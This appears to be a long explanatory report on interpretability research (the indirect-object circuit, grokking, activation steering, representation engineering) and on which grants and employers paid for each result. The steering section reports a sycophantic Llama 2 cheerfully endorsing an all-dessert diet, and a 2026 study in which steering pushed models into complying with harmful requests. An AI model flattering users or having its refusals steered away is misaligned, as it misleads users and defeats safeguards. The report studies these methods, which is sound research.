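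This method suits models better than patients because a researcher can run a model on the same sentence under any combination of changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a longer version of the work, that a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

In a related test with pronouns, changing ten of GPT-2 small's attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144. Vig and colleagues suggested next measuring effects along particular paths through a model, which path patching does for attention heads.

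### How much of the behaviour does the circuit explain?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. In the first test, which they call faithfulness, they checked whether the circuit could still do the task after they ablated every head outside it. They replaced each of those heads' outputs with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who received the drink but keeps the grammar. The circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, so it recovered 87% of the behaviour.

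That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares averages, so sentences on which the circuit does too well can cancel out sentences on which it does badly. The team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, and its average was only 0.1 away from the full model's. A circuit can therefore score well even when it leaves out relevant parts.

Completeness is a harder test. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task alone, a researcher who finds only one of them will still get a perfect score for faithfulness. To check for missing parts, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared how the two behaved. They behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But when the team searched for the most damaging set, adding one head at a time, the gap between the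 two reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly. The model evidently uses something that the circuit leaves out, but the worst sets mixed heads from several classes in ways the team couldn't interpret.

The last test, minimality, checks whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Every head had some effect, although for some it was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

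The explanation also covers only the attention heads. The team left the MLP blocks in place throughout and did not work out what they contribute. The model could no longer do the task when the team removed every MLP block after the first layer.

Still, the circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds Mary by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team concedes that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

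It is less clear how far the result extends beyond these sentences. The team chose the task partly because it looked tractable, so their success is weak evidence of how easily researchers could explain a typical behaviour. They also suspect that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the answer, but some of these did not attend to either name.

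The team soon preferred another Redwood method, causal scrubbing, for checking proposed circuits. Researchers who later automated the search for circuits used the indirect-object-identification circuit as a test case. It is a useful benchmark, but an automated method that finds the same heads may also have the same gaps.

### Redwood's donors

All five authors give Redwood as their affiliation, and Jacob Steinhardt also gives the University of California, Berkeley. The acknowledgments thank eleven people for feedback and mention no funder, so Redwood's role as direct funder is a strong inference from the authors' employment. Tax filings confirm that Redwood paid one author, its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris. He received $273,567 in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a page that compiles the filings. Such filings name only officers and the best-paid staff,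 so the other authors' absence is little evidence that Redwood didn't pay them. Berkeley probably paid for some of Steinhardt's time, but no source confirms this.

Nearly all of Redwood's income in its first two years came from contributions. Grant pages identify most of it:

| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $9,420,000 in four grants | General support |
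| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2022 | $1,274,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | $10,700,000 over 18 months | General support |

The first and third sums come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, and the second from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022). The page for the $10.7 million grant gives no month, but Open Philanthropy mentioned its "August 2022 support" when it announced a later grant. Good Ventures lists only two early grants, worth $8,790,000, probably because its page is older and omits two small additions.

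The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Bankman-Fried's exchange, also awarded Redwood $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it. Redwood's tax filing for 2022 fits this account, since it reports contributions of $11,974,000, exactly the sum of the grants from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Bankman-Fried's money made up most of Anthropic's early capital, but none of it appears in Redwood's income for 2022, the year the circuit paper came out.

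The 2021 figures match less closely. ProPublica lists $13.9 million in contributions, $4.48 million more than Open Philanthropy's four grants. The source of the difference is unknown. Over the two years, Open Philanthropy supplied about 78% of the contributions and Tallinn 5%, which leaves 17% without a known donor.

The missing donor matters more for this paper than that 17% suggests. Redwood spent only $2.3 million in 2021, began 2022 with net assets of $11.6 million, and spent $12.8 million that year. At a steady rate, the money left over from 2021 would have lasted until late November, and the paper appeared at the start of that month. So Redwood could have completed the work without touching the August grant, using money from a year in which almost a third of its contributions came from an unknown source. Redwood did not publish accounts for individual projects, so this calculation shows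 only that the timing allows it.

The donors did not ask for this particular result. General support lets an organisation decide how to spend the money, and Redwood also used its funds for other research and for Constellation, an office it ran largely for people from other organisations. Open Philanthropy's pages show that it paid for Redwood, but they don't mention the circuit. The two organisations were close, however. The filings for both years list Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, as Redwood's unpaid treasurer. He could have known a good deal about Redwood's plans, but that doesn't show that he or Open Philanthropy chose this project.

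The result belongs under philanthropic grants, with a probable academic contribution through Steinhardt.

### What the team did not have to buy

Path patching requires reading and replacing activations anywhere in the model. Because GPT-2's weights were public, Redwood could do this without OpenAI's permission and without paying to train its own language model. As with other studies of GPT-2, that benefit doesn't count as funding from OpenAI. The team also built on EasyTransformer, a free software library by the researcher Neel Nanda, one of the eleven people they thanked.

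The academic method behind path patching, from Vig and colleagues, had a wider mix of funders, mostly academic with some company money. Jesse Vig was then at the Palo Alto Research Center, a commercial laboratory, and most of his co-authors were at Harvard. A Siebel Fellowship supported Sebastian Gehrmann, and Harvard's Mind, Brain, and Behavior Initiative supported Yonatan Belinkov. Sharon Qian and Yaron Singer had funding from the US National Science Foundation and the United States–Israel Binational Science Foundation, as well as research awards from Google and Facebook.

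In the longer version, Vig and colleagues name only the Siebel Fellowship, the Harvard initiative and Vig's former employer. They leave out the government grants and the awards from two technology companies, although Qian and Singer are still among the authors.

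## Who paid for the explanations of grokking?

The best-known explanation of grokking also exists in two versions. The published paper names no funder, but an earlier forum post acknowledges a grant programme funded by FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange.

Grokking happens when a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in 2022. They trained small transformers on several mathematical tasks and tested them on unseen examples. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the new ones, which normally means that more training won't help. But when the team kept training them, accuracy on the new examples often rose sharply.

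To explain grokking, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 + 50 gives 37). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those, then took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the others right.

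### Addition as rotation

The network had learned to add by turning around a circle, like the hour hand of a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is a turn of 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. That is the correct answer to 9 + 5 modulo 12, and no division is needed because a full turn ends where it started.

For addition modulo 113, the circle has 113 positions. The network represents a number a by the angle wa, where

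w = 2πk / 113

and k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how far the angle turns each time a goes up by one. The network stores the sine and cosine of the angle, which together fix a point on the circle. It then adds a and b in three steps:

1. The embedding, the table that turns each input into a list of activations, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP block multiply these and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry:
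   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

On the clock, the candidate 2 would score 1, its neighbour 3 would score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, would score −1.

With 113 positions the gaps are much smaller, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network gets around this by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five cosines peak together only at the correct answer. If they counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2. The choice of frequencies seems arbitrary, since networks with different random starting weights end up using different ones.

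Several kinds of evidence supported the team's account. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the embedding noticeably used only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Five of the six mattered later in the network. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP block, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

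Ablations also supported the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When the team removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

This explanation is more complete than the one for the indirect-object-identification circuit, but the network is far simpler and performs only one task. Some details are still unexplained, such as why the embedding stores a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use.

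### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they checked copies saved during training to see when it had started using them. They measured the restricted loss by keeping only those frequencies in the output, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. They measured the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training examples, which shows how well it can do by memory alone.

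The network memorised the training data until about epoch 1,400. During that time, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was not yet relying on rotation.

From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, accuracy on new pairs stayed low, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. This means the network was gradually building the rotation method and relying less on memory. The team call this phase circuit formation.

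In the last phase, cleanup, which ran until about epoch 14,000, the network lost what it had memorised and its accuracy on new pairs jumped. It had already formed the circuit by then, but the leftover memorisation had been interfering with its answers.

The team think that weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking weights unless they are useful, drives the change. Both methods can get the training examples right, but rotation does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. In their experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never grokked this task. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and the network improved on training pairs and new pairs at the same time.

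The forum post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) suggests why the amount of data matters. Memorising takes more effort with every extra example, while a general rule takes the same effort however many there are. Grokking should therefore appear when there is just enough data for the rule to take slightly less effort than memorising. Nanda and Lieberum produced it in other tasks by searching for that amount. In five-digit addition it took 700 examples, out of about 10 billion possible sums.

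These results count against an earlier suggestion by Beren Millidge that a network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it happens to find one that generalizes. A random walk would not make steady progress for 8,000 epochs. The results don't settle whether grokking always requires weight decay. Vimal Thilak and colleagues had argued that an instability in the training procedure can produce grokking without it.

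Both measurements also depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so they can't predict when an unfamiliar network will suddenly improve. Nanda thinks people overrate the rotation algorithm and the account of grokking. In a later review of the post, he wrote that its main value was to prove that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. Barez and colleagues give it roughly that place in their history, listing it with induction heads and the indirect-object-identification circuit among the studies that brought this style of research to language models.

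### Later explanations

Other teams have since revised parts of the account. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues at MIT showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's design can make it learn a different method of adding on a circle. Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the analysis from addition to other operations with a similar algebraic structure. At DeepMind, Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed the idea that networks end up using the general method because it is more efficient. They predicted that a network that has grokked will go back to memorising if trained further on too little data, and confirmed this in experiments.

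Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that weight decay is only half of the explanation. On their analysis, it spaces the numbers' embeddings evenly, but that isn't enough for the network to answer new pairs correctly. The network answers a new pair by imitating a nearby training pair that has the same answer, so the choice of training pairs limits how accurate it can be. Networks in earlier studies reached 100% accuracy because their training pairs were picked at random and so covered the whole table. Gu and colleagues also propose a simpler measure of progress that needs no Fourier transform, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers.

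Gu and colleagues' theory adds to the earlier account more than it contradicts it, since Nanda and colleagues had also found that the training data affect whether a network groks. The theory may also apply to more kinds of networks. Some researchers had suspected that only transformers grok, until Andrey Gromov and others found the same delay in simpler networks. Gu and colleagues used their theory to design a task on which ResNet-18, a much deeper network built for images, also groks.

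### The grant in the forum post

The 2023 paper has five authors. It lists Neel Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt under the University of California, Berkeley. Its acknowledgments thank dozens of people but name no funder.

Nanda and Lieberum had published the first version as a post on 15 August 2022. Its acknowledgments end with "Generously supported by the FTX regrantor program". This counts as "stated in the paper", which includes the post that released a result. From the published paper alone, a reader would have to record the lead author's funding as unknown.

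The FTX Future Fund ran the programme. According to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*, it gave each part-time grantmaker, called a regrantor, a budget of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend within about six months. The first group had 21 members. Regrantors found projects and recommended grants, and the fund's staff checked each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, before paying the recipient.

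The Future Fund was therefore the direct funder, and the regrantor was an adviser, much like the recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future Fund did not plan to publish the regrantors' names, but it put its public grants online later in 2022. The post doesn't give the amount, the regrantor's name or the period the money covered.

It is also unclear how much of the research depended on the grant. Nanda wrote in *Interlude*, a post on his website, that he had left Anthropic a few months earlier and had since been taking time off and trying some independent research. He added that he took up grokking on holiday because the puzzle interested him. He may have started the work on his savings and received the grant later. When he wrote the post, he was looking for an intern or research assistant, so he probably had, or expected to have, more money than he needed to live on.

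FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after the post and before the conference paper, which may be why the paper doesn't mention the programme. Alternatively, the grant may have covered only the first version, or the authors may have dropped the mention when they rewrote the text for a conference. None of these explanations would change who supported the work up to August.

Bankman-Fried's money had a different role in each of three results. At Anthropic it bought shares, so it counts as lab budget. Redwood was awarded a grant but never received it. The grokking work was awarded a philanthropic grant that seems to have been paid, since the post's acknowledgements mention support already given by the programme.

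### Open Philanthropy's $70,000

Open Philanthropy also gave Nanda a $70,000 grant "to support his independent research on interpretability". That would cover about eight months of work at the Long-Term Future Fund's rough figure of $100,000 per person per year. There is little evidence that this grant paid for the grokking paper.

The grant page gives no date and doesn't mention grokking. Its wording suggests that the grant dates from the period between Nanda leaving Anthropic, some months before August 2022, and joining Google DeepMind. He was still independent when he recorded an interview for the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023), released on 4 February 2023. The team turned the post into a conference paper during this period, so the grant could have paid for some of that work.

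Open Philanthropy's grant is less likely to have paid for the original research. Nanda and Lieberum thanked one funder in August 2022, and they would probably have thanked Open Philanthropy too if it had been funding the project by then. The published paper, where a later grant would appear, doesn't mention the grant either. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy supported Nanda's research, but it may not have paid for this paper.

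### The other authors

The paper describes what each author did, which helps to show whose time needed paying for.

| Author | Main contribution | Who probably paid | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Worked out the algorithm, the two loss measures and the three phases | FTX Future Fund for the first version; unclear afterwards | Stated in the post; then unknown |
| Tom Lieberum | Found a minimal network that groks and noticed its repeating patterns | Perhaps the same FTX grant | Unknown |
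| Lawrence Chan | Framed and wrote much of the paper; checked the results on other networks | Berkeley | Inferred from the employer |
| Jess Smith | Ran experiments with other settings and random starting weights | No indication | Unknown |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Suggested presenting the results as progress measures; edited the text | Berkeley | Inferred from the employer |

Lieberum's entry is uncertain because the post thanks the programme on behalf of the whole project without saying who received the money. He was a master's student in Amsterdam when he checked Anthropic's induction heads earlier in 2022.

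The two Berkeley authors mattered most in turning the post into a paper. Nanda credits Chan with almost all the work of making it meet academic conventions. He guesses that formal publication accounted for less than half of the work's effect in drawing people into the field, and that success on Twitter did more to make it known. So the academic contribution probably improved the paper more than it affected the original discovery.

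### The residency and Anthropic's mentoring

Nanda also thanks two organisations for help other than money. The first is the Schelling Residency, which gave him "an excellent research environment during the distillation stage", when he was turning the results into a readable paper. An organisation counts as a funder here only if the wording is about money, so this is in-kind support. The residency may also have covered his living costs, but the paper doesn't mention a stipend, and it is unknown who ran or paid for the residency.

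The second is Anthropic's interpretability team. Nanda thanks them, and Chris Olah above all, for mentoring "without which this investigation would never have happened". Nanda co-authored both the paper that first described induction heads and the larger study that followed. The grokking analysis takes its basic method from that work, and the sudden appearance of induction heads gave him the idea of treating grokking as a phase change.

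Anthropic did not fund the grokking project, which Nanda began after leaving the company. But it had paid his salary while he learned to do this kind of research, and it had paid Olah's salary too. Any share of that money assigned to the grokking paper would be arbitrary, because Anthropic had hired Nanda for its own projects and he used the same training in everything he did afterwards. A tally of grants leaves out this training, although Nanda ranks it above any other help he received.

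People are generous in acknowledgments, so his claim that the work would never have happened otherwise may be too strong. According to the post, a friend of his had independently found the same algorithm while exploring grokking. This is only an anecdote, and the friend may have had similar training, but it suggests that someone else could have found the algorithm, even if a full analysis of the network would have taken longer.

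### Did low costs bring in academics?

Universities and public research institutes employed more of the researchers who explained grokking than of those who worked on induction heads, superposition or the indirect-object-identification circuit, where each paper had at most one author from such an institution. Two of the main grokking paper's five authors were at Berkeley. Whole teams at MIT studied grokking, first under Ziming Liu, who mapped the conditions that lead to memorising, grokking or immediate learning, and later under Zhong. Gu's team came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Sun Yat-sen University. OpenAI employees discovered grokking, and DeepMind employees wrote one of the main explanations.

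Academic funding therefore probably played a larger part in this case. But the count covers only where the researchers worked, which is weak evidence of who funds a university group.

The low cost of computing clearly helped. Going by the dimensions in the paper, the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed has about 230,000 weights, and the largest model in the induction-heads study was more than 50,000 times bigger. Nanda and Lieberum recommended the problem to newcomers partly because the experiments run easily in Colab, a Google notebook service that anyone can use in a web browser. The main expense was the time of people who could interpret the weights, and Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort.

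Cheap experiments can't be the only reason academics studied grokking, because the toy models of superposition were just as small and that study came almost entirely from Anthropic. Grokking also attracted academics because, as Nanda points out in his review, people already cared about it for reasons unrelated to interpretability. A network that suddenly learns a rule long after memorising the answers is a puzzle for anyone who studies how learning works, and a university researcher could work on it without access to a company's models.

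## Who paid for activation steering?

In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while the model runs. This changes the model's output but not its weights.

Three versions of the method appeared in 2023: activation addition, inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for activation addition, although the current paper on it names no funder. Harvard probably paid for much of inference-time intervention, and Anthropic for part of contrastive activation addition.

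### Love minus Hate

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, make a steering vector from two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the model on each prompt and save the activations at one layer. Subtracting one set from the other cancels much of what the prompts have in common and leaves a direction that roughly represents the contrast. They then run the model on the user's prompt and add a multiple of that difference at the same layer:

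steering vector = activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate"

new activations = old activations + c × steering vector

The number c, usually between 3 and 15, sets the strength. The team add the vector only at the start of the prompt, and attention heads carry its influence to later positions.

Their main test model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 1,600 activations at each position. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the Love minus Hate vector, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

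These examples make the method look better than it is. The team published the best of three attempts for each vector and left out one of the twelve vectors because its results were unimpressive. They also spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one.

The team ran a more systematic test with a vector for weddings and the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". When they added the vector at layer 6, more than 90% of 200 continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without it. The model's answers to general-knowledge questions barely changed.

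The team tested whether a steering vector merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. They took a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" that worked at layer 20 and replaced it with the difference between the two words' entries in the embedding table. The anger almost disappeared, so most of the effect came from what the layers in between had computed. Steering also hurt the model's predictions less than an extra word did. Putting "weddings" in front of unrelated sentences raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, by 13%, while the wedding vector left it almost unchanged.

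### How well did it compare with other methods?

A later version of the paper adds tests on OPT, a free language model from Meta. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT's text by about a sixth, from 0.134 to 0.112. The team also tried to turn positive text negative and vice versa. They compared steering with FUDGE and PREADD, which adjust the model's choice of words instead of its activations. A sentiment classifier scored success, and a higher disfluency score means less natural text.

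| Method | Success, positive to negative | Disfluency | Success, negative to positive | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered OPT | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.445 | 9.38 |
| Activation addition | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.564 | 20.95 |
| FUDGE | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.551 | 22.7 |
| PREADD | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.624 | 67.1 |

Activation addition was clearly weaker than both rival methods at making text negative. It did about as well as FUDGE at making text positive, and its text was much more fluent than PREADD's, though less than half as fluent as OPT's own by this measure. The team call their results state of the art, but their best score for making text positive, 0.669, came from steering Llama 3. That is a newer model, and they report no results for the rival methods on it. Some of the figures for those methods also come from earlier work that used different settings for choosing words, so small differences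 in the table mean little.

### Steering towards truth

Inference-time intervention has a narrower aim, which is to make a model more truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard changed the output of selected attention heads. They first trained a small classifier on each head's activations to find the heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. As the model writes, the method shifts those heads at every new token:

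new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength.

The team tested the method on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Its truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. That gain is much larger than activation addition's on toxicity, but the two figures measure different things. The Harvard team also used labelled answers from TruthfulQA to find the directions, so the gain is most informative about questions of that kind. The model also became less helpful, because a model can avoid saying anything false by not really answering.

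### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts picks up accidents of wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers usually cite them as Rimsky and colleagues, after the surname that the first author used in the published version.)

Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-choice question, followed by a different answer letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the answers are yes and no. The team compute

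steering vector = average of (activations with the answer that shows the behaviour − activations with the opposite answer)

and add it at every position after the user's prompt. As the two prompts differ in only one token, most of what is peculiar to the question cancels out.

They tried steering seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, Meta's conversational model. One was corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model. In the version with 13 billion weights, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57. It rose to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. Written instructions to be corrigible raised the probability to 0.79 without steering and 0.93 with it, so steering could add to the effect of a prompt.

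Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was an exception. Its score in the same test fell slightly from 0.63 both when the team added the vector (to 0.60) and when they subtracted it (to 0.56). This doesn't fit their statement that the method consistently steers all seven behaviours in multiple-choice tests. The vector worked better on open questions. With it, the smaller Llama 2 model enthusiastically agreed with a user who proposed eating only dessert at every meal.

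Steering had little effect on general knowledge, but large multipliers made the text worse, as they had for activation addition.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Activation steering has become a standard tool. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) calls it a key method for controlling language models. Researchers still commonly find the steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another. Representation engineering uses similar vectors as part of a broader programme, and some researchers now steer with features from sparse autoencoders.

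Researchers also understand its weaknesses better. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition doesn't adjust for how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. It makes the same change whether the model was about to refuse a request or comply, so the same setting can have different results in different conversations.

Pham and colleagues describe a weakness in using averages. If the activations for harmful requests lie far from zero on both sides along some direction, while those for harmless requests stay close to zero, and both groups average zero, subtracting one average from the other gives no difference. Their method converts the activations into a longer list of numbers with a random nonlinear transformation, steers them in that form, and converts them back. In one test, they steered models into complying with harmful requests.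 When they steered at all positions, their method succeeded more often than an existing one on every model. The technique can therefore strengthen a model's refusals or help someone get past them.

### Who had the idea first?

Adding vectors to change a network's output is older than any of the three versions. In 2013, researchers found that taking the embedding of "king", subtracting that of "man" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector close to the embedding of "queen". Others later used similar arithmetic to add smiles to computer-generated faces.

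Turner and colleagues name *Plug and Play Language Models* (2020), by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, as an early forerunner in language models. Its method used a separate classifier for each desired quality, such as a positive tone, to determine how to adjust the activations. In 2022, Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters extracted steering vectors from a language model, but they had to find each one by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training. Activation addition gets its vector by subtraction, which takes minutes and needs no training.

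Company money and philanthropy probably paid for much of this earlier work. Most of the 2020 paper's authors worked at Uber's AI laboratory. Subramani and Peters worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The only evidence for either funding source is where the authors worked.

Turner's group first used subtraction on a small network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They compared its activations with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted the difference, which they called the "cheese vector", the mouse ignored the cheese. They posted their results on GPT-2 XL in May 2023, and the Harvard paper followed in June.

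Li's team at Harvard cite Turner's work, but Turner and colleagues say that Li's team developed their similar method independently. This is good evidence, because Turner's team had the most to gain from claiming that the idea had spread from them. A month would also have been very little time to design, run and write up the Harvard experiments. So some form of steering would probably have appeared in mid-2023 even if the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down Turner's team.

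### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

The current version of *Activation Addition* thanks more than two dozen people but no funder. An earlier version lists three of its six authors under SERI MATS, two as independent, and Gavin Leech under the University of Bristol and Arb Research, a research consultancy. As with grokking, the original forum post does credit a funder, in this case the Long-Term Future Fund, for a grant.

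The fund confirms this in its report on sixteen months of grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which lists $115,411 for a team led by Alex Turner "for their post on steering vectors". The money covered stipends, office space and travel for five people, the same number the post credits. Because the authors and the funder name each other, this is the best-documented grant for any of the results so far.

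The fund made other grants to the same people:

| Recipient | Decision | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Udell | October 2022 | $100,000 | A year of research and explanatory writing with Turner's group |
| Alex Turner and team | March 2023 | $115,411 | Research on controlling a policy network |
| Alex Turner | April 2023 | $220,000 | A year of research, including interpretability |
| Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid | Between May 2023 and March 2024 | $40,000 | Turning the forum posts into academic papers |

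A policy network chooses actions, like the network in the maze, so the $115,411 grant was originally for the research with the mouse and the cheese. The language-model result grew out of that research. Udell's stipend probably also paid for some of the steering work, since he wrote and edited much of the post during that year.

It is less clear which work the $220,000 grant funded. The fund had not yet paid it out when Bergal and colleagues wrote their report. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund with the same grantmakers, says on its page *Alexander Turner* that Turner had already produced one paper with the money, but it doesn't identify the paper.

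The fund also gave stipends to two people whom the authors thank for practical help. Garrett Baker, who ran tests on another model, received $96,000 for a year of alignment research, and Rusheb Shah, who helped with engineering, received $50,000 for six months of study and collaboration. The fund had also given SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022. These grants weren't specifically for steering, but they show how much of the group around Turner depended on one small grantmaker.

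Oliver Habryka, who assessed the $220,000 grant, explained why the fund had supported Turner over several years. He strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's research but thought it was of high quality and more insightful than expected. He described the steering work as the kind of "obvious thing to try that could maybe help". The fund was mainly betting on Turner as a researcher, and Habryka considered its grants to him among the best it had made in recent years.

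Some of this money came from Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022. If the same share applied to the $115,411, about $52,000 of it came from Open Philanthropy, and ultimately mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy, though the fund was by then trying to become more independent of it.

### Paying to turn a post into a paper

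The $40,000 grant paid for adapting the research for academic readers. The main research was already finished and online, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) in *May 2023 to March 2024*. The nonprofit FAR AI administered the money, which let Thiergart and MacDiarmid work with outside writers on the new versions. Leech wrote most of the main text of *Activation Addition* from the earlier post, so the grant probably paid for at least part of his work.

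The fund's managers hoped that academic criticism would make the research more rigorous and draw more machine-learning researchers into AI safety. They also thought hiring writers would be cheaper than asking experienced safety researchers to learn academic conventions. They worried most that better steering might make AI products more profitable and so speed up the development of more powerful systems. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, guessed that the grant was still the right decision.

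By the time of that report, the grant had led to two preprints, one on GPT-2 XL and one on the maze, but neither had appeared at a conference or in a journal. Another author, Vazquez, ran the toxicity and sentiment tests for the later version of *Activation Addition*, and it is unknown who paid for that work.

The grants mainly paid for people's time, and equipment accounted for little of the cost. The authors list a single workstation graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A5000, and found most of their example vectors within minutes.

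### Harvard, Anthropic and MATS

Inference-time intervention was probably paid for with academic funds, since all five authors worked at Harvard. One of them, Martin Wattenberg, had contributed to the superposition paper. The employer is only a rough guide to who funded a university group's work.

The contrastive activation addition paper has a more mixed set of authors. It lists three of the six, Nina Panickssery, Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger, under Anthropic. Nick Gabrieli was at Harvard, Julian Schulz at the University of Göttingen, and Turner at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

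Attributing the whole paper to lab budget would overstate Anthropic's share. Panickssery began steering Llama 2 as a MATS scholar in the summer of 2023, with Hubinger as mentor, so the affiliation in the paper may reflect a later job. The Long-Term Future Fund may have paid for part of Turner's time, since it gave him $220,000 for a year of research starting at about that point. In 2022 the fund had also given him $31,500 to top up a fellowship at the Berkeley centre. The best entry is a mix of lab budget, philanthropy and academic funds, in unknown proportions.

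Two companies helped without paying the outside authors. Anthropic had already published most of the multiple-choice questions the team used, and Meta had released Llama 2's weights. With these, the team could make a steering vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor. For comparison, they fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 model on 1,000 examples, which took ten minutes on two processors.

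## Who paid for representation engineering?

Philanthropy probably paid for most of the early work on representation engineering, which uses directions in a language model's activations to monitor the model and to change what it does. *Representation Engineering*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues, named the approach in October 2023, five months after Turner's team posted their steering results on GPT-2 XL. The paper has no acknowledgements, so the evidence about funding comes from the authors' employers, grant pages and a list of projects that used a free computing cluster.

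### Reading honesty from activations

Zou and colleagues start with a concept such as honesty and look for a direction that represents it, without asking which components compute it. This is a top-down approach, whereas researchers who look for circuits work from the bottom up, starting with single heads or neurons.

To find a direction for honesty, they take a set of true statements and run each through the model twice. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a dishonest one. They save the activations at each token of the statement and subtract one set from the other. Then they apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the line along which a set of points varies most. That line gives the reading vector, v, and any new text gets a score at each token:

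honesty score = v · activations

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so the score is high when the activations extend far in the direction of v.

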